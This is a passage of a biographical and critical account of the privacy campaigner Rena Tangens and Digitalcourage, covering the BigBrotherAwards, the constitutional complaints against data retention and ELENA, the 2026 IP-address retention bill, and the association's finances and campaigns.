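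The organisers could not reach Google in 2013. The post office returned their invitation from the company's Hamburg address as undeliverable, although Google Street View showed a crowd of employees outside the building. E-mails and faxes failed too. The objections came from people in the technology scene, who were angry because they found Google pleasant and useful. The speech had anticipated them, conceding that the service was great but arguing that its usefulness did not make Google any less of a monopoly.

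### Whether the awards work

Tangens believes the awards often have direct consequences, and she gives three main examples besides Metro. After Payback's award, a consumer protection association sued the company, which had to recall its registration forms and revise its data protection terms. The mail-order division of the coffee company Tchibo protested against its award, but several years later quietly stopped renting out customers' addresses. After CSC, an IT company whose American parent worked for secret services, won an award, the authorities changed their procurement rules to exclude companies with links to foreign secret services. Several federal states cancelled their contracts with CSC.

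All three examples come from the organiser of the awards, who gives neither dates nor documents for them. Even if every detail is right, they show only that each change came after the award. The consumer association may have had its own reasons to sue Payback, and "several years" is a long time for the award to take effect at Tchibo. In CSC's case, the obvious alternative explanation is Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which had put pressure on German authorities to reconsider such contracts.

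The effect of the returned letter to Google is easier to trace. A few days after the 2013 ceremony, the federation of German consumer organisations formally warned Google that its "dead letter box" broke the law on online services. The organisers had exposed this fault by trying to deliver an invitation, though it was a small matter compared with breaking up the company.

Tangens also credits the awards with reviving public concern about privacy. She cites an EU study in which 86 per cent of Germans surveyed in 2008 were concerned about whether organisations protected the personal information they held. The figure was never above 61 per cent in the three earlier surveys, from 1991, 1996 and 2003.

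The survey can't show that the awards caused the rise. It did not ask whether people had heard of them, so we can't compare those who had with those who hadn't. Four measurements in 17 years also give little indication of when opinion began to change. At least 25 percentage points of the increase came after 2003, when the awards were already three years old. In that period, opponents of data retention were building a mass campaign, and politicians were still passing the surveillance laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Either the campaign or the laws could have worried people. A better test would compare Germany with similar countries that had no awards, before and after 2000.

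Some of the organisers' updates treat events that support their criticism as evidence that the awards had an effect. *425 Millionen Dollar Strafe für Google!* (BigBrotherAwards, 2025) reports that an American jury ordered Google to pay 425 million dollars for collecting data from about 98 million users who had switched tracking off. The verdict supports what the awards jury in Bielefeld had said about Google, but the users did not need the German award in order to sue.

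There is also evidence that the awards do not deter politicians. Alexander Dobrindt, who won in 2025, was the 14th interior minister to receive one, and the awards to the 13 before him evidently did not deter him. Borchers tells a particularly discouraging story about Peter Beuth, the interior minister of Hesse, who won in 2019 for buying analysis software from the American company Palantir. Nancy Faeser, then an opposition politician, praised the decision. Later, as federal interior minister, she drew up her own security package, which included facial recognition.

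Tangens argues that the awards also prevent some plans from going ahead, because data protection officers warn their managers that a plan might win one. This is plausible, and Telekom's anxious enquiry in 2008 fits it, but outsiders can check almost nothing about a plan that a company drops in private. The awards' effect on the news is easier to see. The organisers' press list for the 2025 ceremony, on the BigBrotherAwards website, has two television reports and 22 entries for articles, including ones in *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and many regional papers.

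### The ceremonies of 2025 and 2026

At the 25th anniversary ceremony on 10 October 2025, Tangens was a juror and gave the speech on "cutting bureaucracy". Again there was no single winner. She argued that companies use the phrase to get rid of data, consumer and environmental protection rules they dislike. She then called on authorities, schools, universities and businesses to move away from Microsoft, Google and Amazon as quickly as possible.

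Two other awards that evening concerned AI. Rosengart gave the technology prize to Google because its assistant Gemini arrived on Android phones through an update and was hard to switch off. He quoted Google's advice not to tell Gemini anything confidential, since human reviewers might read the conversation. In *Federal Minister of the Interior Alexander Dobrindt*, Niekrenz (2025) criticised the minister's plans for Palantir's software and for face-search engines, which compare a photograph with pictures from across the internet. She said the Palantir software would be used to predict crimes as well as solve them.

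The jury also gave awards to two courts that had ruled in Amazon's favour. The Hanover Administrative Court had found it lawful for the company to continuously measure its warehouse staff's performance, although the state's data protection officer considered this a serious interference with informational self-determination. The jury objected to the practice despite the ruling. According to a headline in Ground News' *Hanover Administrative Court accepts Big Brother Award 2025*, the court accepted the prize.

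Tangens was on the jury again for the ceremony on 25 September 2026, where padeluun performed a poem about surveillance. Dobrindt won for the second year running, this time for a plan to turn the tax number into a universal personal number that authorities could use to link their records. The European Commission won for its "Digital Omnibus", a package of laws that would loosen data protection. According to *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026* (anubis, 2026), one provision would let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Deutsche Telekom received a "preventive" award for a planned merger with its American subsidiary, which could bring calls within Germany under American surveillance law.

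The Protestant Church in northern Germany was the first church to receive a BigBrotherAward, which it won for requiring its parishes to use Microsoft's services. The church told the blogger fxneumann that it did not recognise itself in Weichert's speech (*So antwortet die Nordkirche auf ihren Big Brother Award*, 2026).

The technology award went to the opticians Fielmann and Apollo for selling Ray-Ban/Meta glasses, which can take pictures and record sound. Niekrenz called the glasses "disguised stalkerware" in the award speech, Bergt (2026) reports in *Big Brother Award wegen Smart Glasses*. Men have used them to film women secretly in gyms and swimming pools and have put recordings of strangers online. Scheibchen (2026), in *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“*, also refers to reports that workers in Kenya had to look through recordings to prepare them for training AI,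 and that some showed naked people.

The opticians did not design the glasses and can't control what customers do with them, but Niekrenz argued that they share the blame because they make the product normal by letting people try it on in any German high street. Hamburg's data protection authority found, as anubis mentions, that the small light on the frame does not give people enough warning of a recording, which strengthens her case. Tangens and padeluun had described the same danger in their 2013 Google speech about Google Glass, an earlier pair of camera glasses. They predicted that its wearers would collect data for the company as "human drones" on trains, at parties and in meetings.

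## Court complaints, a new name, honours and present work

FoeBuD and its allies brought complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe in 2007 and 2010, each time with tens of thousands of complainants. A BigBrotherAward can embarrass a minister, but the court can strike down a law, as it showed when it stopped the census in 1983.

### How a mass complaint works

Anyone in Germany who believes that a new law violates their basic rights can file a constitutional complaint within a year. The court charges no fee. One complainant is enough, and more do not strengthen the legal argument, because a law that the court declares void is void for everybody.

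The number of participants matters outside the courtroom too. A lawyer drafts one complaint, and each participant signs a power of attorney authorising the lawyer to act for them. This makes them parties to the case, a bigger commitment than signing a petition. The paperwork is also useful for publicity. Bendrath, Hornung and Pfitzmann mention in *Surveillance in Germany* that the campaigners against data retention had to take their paperwork to Karlsruhe in huge moving boxes, which made a good photograph.

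### Data retention

A law of 21 December 2007 required German telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months. The records showed who had contacted whom, for how long and from where, but not what people said or which websites they visited. The law implemented a 2006 EU directive.

Resistance had begun two years earlier, when the European Parliament adopted the directive on 14 December 2005. Hundreds of angry readers commented on the news at Heise, and the activist Bettina Winsemann invited those who wanted to do more than complain to join a mailing list. Two weeks later some of them met at the Chaos Computer Club's congress. The group became the Arbeitskreis Vorratsdatenspeicherung (working group on data retention), or AK Vorrat, a coalition of organisations and individuals. It had no staff or money at first and organised itself through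 a wiki.

The lawyers Patrick Breyer and Meinhard Starostik drafted the complaint. Breyer had written his dissertation on data retention, and Bendrath and colleagues doubt that the campaign would have reached the court without experts like him. More than 34,000 people gave Starostik their power of attorney, which made the case the largest constitutional complaint in German history at the time.

Tangens dates the filing to 31 December 2007. EDRi's *German Federal Constitutional Court rejects data retention law* supports her date, as its references include an AK Vorrat press conference about the complaint from that day. Bendrath and colleagues give 1 January 2008, when the law took effect, and Digitalcourage (2026) gives only the year 2008 in a statement on a later bill. The court's file number also ends in 08, presumably because the court did not register the case until the new year.

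Meanwhile the protest moved into the streets. In June 2006, 250 people marched in Berlin. A few months later, 350 joined the first march under the motto "Freiheit statt Angst" ("Freedom not Fear") in Bielefeld, on the afternoon before the BigBrotherAwards. In September 2007, 15,000 marched in Berlin. On 11 October 2008 Tangens counted about 50,000 there, while Bendrath and colleagues put the number between 50,000 and 70,000. By her account, more than 160 organisations supported the call to demonstrate, including trade unions, doctors' associations, parties from the Liberals to the Left, and the Protestant church's telephone crisis line, whose callers had reason not to want a record of their calls.

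The court restricted the use of the stored data by interim orders in 2008 and declared the law void on 2 March 2010. Companies had to delete the data they had collected. According to the court's press release, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010), the judges found that such records can reveal people's political affiliations, weaknesses and movements even without the content of their calls, and can leave citizens with a "diffuse and alarming feeling of being watched". They also suggested that some calls, such as those to anonymous crisis lines, might need absolute protection from the authorities.

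But the judges held that retaining data for six months could be constitutional if a law guaranteed very high data security, limited direct use of the data to serious crimes and grave dangers, required a judge's approval and made sure that the people concerned found out. They added that such storage must remain an exception, and that one store of this kind leaves the state much less room to create others.

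The complainants also failed to get the case referred to the European Court of Justice, which they hoped would annul the directive itself. The German judges saw no need for a referral, because the directive left Germany enough freedom to write a law that complied with its constitution. The civil rights group Humanistische Union criticised this in *Karlsruhe hat gesprochen* on the day of the ruling and warned that data retention had not been ruled out for good.

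### ELENA

The ruling came just in time for a second complaint, which was due by 1 April 2010, less than a month later. It concerned ELENA, the "electronic income statement", a central database of employees' pay and other details. Tangens and her colleagues regarded ELENA as another form of data retention because it stored information about people nobody suspected of anything.

They had prepared for this at an activists' congress in January. Starostik had drafted the complaint, and the website and press releases were ready. More than 22,000 people joined within 14 days. According to Tangens, each had to fill in an online form, print it, sign it and send it to Bielefeld by post. On 31 March a van full of ring binders left for Karlsruhe.

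The government later abolished ELENA. Tangens says it did so because the scheme violated data protection, and that no court proceedings were necessary. In its self-portrait for EDRi, the association credits its constitutional complaint with the abolition. This is plausible, because the government had just lost one case about mass storage and could expect to lose another. But both accounts come from the campaigners, and the government could have had other reasons to drop an expensive database, so it is safer to say that the complaint contributed to the abolition than that it led to it.

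Tangens's own part is hard to separate from the association's because she writes "we" throughout. The lawyers wrote the complaints. For the campaign against data retention, Bendrath and colleagues credit FoeBuD with sending flyers and posters through its online shop, while the computer scientists' group FIfF lent a bank account. For ELENA, the association also collected the signatures. Digitalcourage's *About Us* describes the association's usual contribution to such cases as organisational support, funding and research. Tangens was therefore one of the organisers of both complaints rather than their author.

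### Where the law stands now

Parliament passed a revised data retention law in 2015. The authorities suspended the storage requirement in 2017 because its legality was too uncertain, and later governments could not agree on a replacement.

The present government wants a narrower version. Its cabinet adopted a bill on 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *German Government’s draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*, and sent it to the Bundestag, the German parliament, in June. Internet access providers would have to store their customers' IP addresses for three months. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection at a given moment. Police who find one in, say, the records of a fraudulent online shop can ask the provider which customer was using it. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung,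 2026) calls the IP address the most efficient lead in nearly all such cases and often the only one. Providers now keep the addresses for a few days, if at all.

Unlike the 2007 law, the bill does not require companies to store who telephoned whom. It also uses the lower requirements that the 2010 ruling set for identifying the customer behind a known IP address. The judges required a concrete suspicion and a notice to the person concerned, but no list of serious crimes and no judge's approval. The government's bill includes neither a list nor a judge's approval for these requests. Critics object to both omissions and may have good political reasons, but the judgment that FoeBuD and its allies won permits them.

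The three months are easier to attack. In 2024 the European Court of Justice allowed general storage of IP addresses under strict conditions, and only for as long as absolutely necessary. Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the German Pirate Party, cites a Federal Criminal Police analysis of about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. The police could have traced about 85% of the cases to a connection with 14 days of storage and about 90% with 26 days, so almost doubling the period would have added only about five percentage points. The police and the government reply that the figures don't necessarily apply to other crimes. Experts disagreed sharply at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October, according to Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said there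 that the government had no basis for choosing three months.

Opponents prefer a targeted method called "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a company to preserve particular data once there are signs of a crime. The bill also includes this method, initially for up to three months. But a company can't freeze data it has already deleted, which is the government's best argument for storing everyone's addresses. Digitalcourage rejects that conclusion and opposes every form of blanket retention in its entry in the parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Vorratsdatenspeicherung verhindern* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the bill was still before the Bundestag.

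### A new name

FoeBuD became Digitalcourage on 17 November 2012, at its 25th anniversary. The old name parodied the language of the post office, but by 2012 few people got the joke. EDRi reported at the time that the in-joke had become an obstacle to publicity for a group that now worked nationally and beyond. Even the association omits the word *öffentlichen* ("public") from the full name in its own transparency report. The new name recalls *Zivilcourage*, the German word for the courage to stand up for others in public, and also works in English.

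In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US intelligence agency NSA, revealed how closely the United States and its allies were monitoring the world's communications. Tangens writes that more people joined the movement at first, but that many became resigned when the German government did little about the surveillance. Digitalcourage responded with what it calls "digital self-defence", advice on encryption and alternatives to the large platforms. At "crypto parties", volunteers helped people change the settings on their computers and phones.

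### The case against platform monopolies

In her 2020 essay, Tangens writes that data protection law alone won't solve the problem of the companies' power. She regards the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, as a milestone. It applies to any company that does business with people in the EU, wherever it is based, and the fines can be painful. But the big platforms make their money from data about people's behaviour, and she doesn't expect them to give up this business voluntarily.

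Tangens objects to Google's knowledge of individuals and its influence on society. The company decides through its search results what people consider relevant, and it weakens the press by taking much of the newspapers' advertising income. She considers it more powerful than many states, without any democratic legitimation, and concludes that it is a risk to democracy. She and padeluun therefore demanded its break-up in their 2013 award speech.

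By 2020 she also saw competition law as a tool. Germany was preparing to count access to data, as well as sales, when deciding whether a company dominates a market. This matters for search engines because their users pay nothing. Digitalcourage wrote a critique of the draft law with the aid organisation Oxfam, experts on cartel law and green entrepreneurs. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, included in its recommendations Digitalcourage's proposal for the shared European search index that the 2013 speech had called for.

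Competition and privacy can conflict, which is a more serious objection than Google's usefulness. If Google's power comes from its data, an obvious remedy is to make it share that data with its rivals, but then several companies would have the same profiles instead of one.

Tangens doesn't discuss this conflict in the essay, but the search index partly avoids it. The index would contain public web pages but no search histories, so rivals could share it without learning anything about users. They would still lack Google's records of which results people click on, which help Google rank pages. A small search engine that respects privacy might therefore give worse answers, and users who already like Google would have to put up with that.

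### Honours

medienwerk.nrw lists five civic honours for Tangens, in addition to her art prizes. She received the Theodor Heuss Medal, named after West Germany's first president, in 2008 for her commitment to civil rights. In 2014 came the Panter Prize for "everyday heroes" from the Berlin newspaper *taz*, and in 2015 the German Foundation for Consumer Protection honoured her as a "personality of consumer protection". The Bielefeld Women's Prize followed in 2016 and the city's pin of honour in 2018. She is also an honorary member of the Chaos Computer Club, according to the biography printed with her 2020 essay, which gives no year.

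Some of these honours are clearly personal. Only a person can be named a personality of consumer protection, and the women's prize and the honorary membership also point to her as an individual. The Heuss Medal may have gone to her, to the association or to both, because the biography in the essay says she received it for her commitment "with Digitalcourage". The *taz* prize may also have gone to either or both. The short biographies give a reason only for the Heuss Medal and list no civic honour after 2018.

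### Her present office and the association

The July 2025 version of Digitalcourage's transparency report (*Transparenzbericht*) lists Tangens as political managing director, which the BigBrotherAwards website translates as "policy director". She is not on the board, which Daniela Schlegel and Thilo Weichert have chaired since July 2024, with Detlev Sieber as treasurer. The report lists padeluun as artistic director and the post of organisational managing director as vacant.

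When FoeBuD took on Metro in 2004, it had just over 60 members and relied on volunteers. On 1 December 2024, the association had 21 paid staff, many of them part-time, equivalent to about twelve full-time jobs. Another eight people volunteered regularly, and about 30 more helped prepare events such as the BigBrotherAwards.

Digitalcourage's income in 2023 was about 1.3 million euros. Donations brought in 595,000 euros and membership fees 508,000, together 85 per cent of the total. The online shop added 123,000. Staff costs made up 70 per cent of spending, and the association made a loss of about 2,500 euros. It ended the year with 241,000 euros in liquid funds, enough to cover a little over two months of spending at the 2023 rate.

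No single donor gave more than a tenth of the income. Tangens considers such independence essential. She cites Barry Lynn, who worked at a Washington think tank that took money from Google and lost his job soon after praising an EU fine against the company. The order of events doesn't prove that Google wanted him out, but an organisation with thousands of small supporters avoids such doubts. Digitalcourage also received 69,000 euros in grants in 2023, too little to give anyone much control. Foundations and similar bodies gave 31,000 of this, and the transparency report doesn't identify the source of the rest.

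Digitalcourage both campaigns and provides services. It runs an online text editor and a server for the anonymity network Tor, and has published a yearbook since 2017. It holds an annual congress for German activists. "Freedom not Fear" has continued since 2012 as a yearly meeting in Brussels, where activists from several countries set the programme and visit EU politicians.

Digitalcourage also welcomed a European Court of Justice judgment that invalidated the rule requiring fingerprints in identity cards. The judges objected only to how the EU had adopted the rule, so the EU could adopt it again by the correct procedure. Digitalcourage had wanted them to find that compulsory fingerprints were incompatible with fundamental rights.

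The association presented its current campaigns at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, and CCC's *Digitalcourage* lists them. One opposes "chat control", the critics' name for EU plans to have messaging services search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Another opposes "digital coercion", when people can no longer get a service without an app or an online account. This excludes people without smartphones and makes everyone else hand over data for something they could once do anonymously.

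The association also supports the Fediverse, a network of independently run servers whose users can read and answer each other's posts. Nobody owns the whole network, and each operator sets the rules for their own server, much as on the mailboxes that Tangens helped to run in the 1990s. The sources on these campaigns don't show which of them she leads. Her best-documented public appearance of 2025 is her BigBrotherAwards speech in October.
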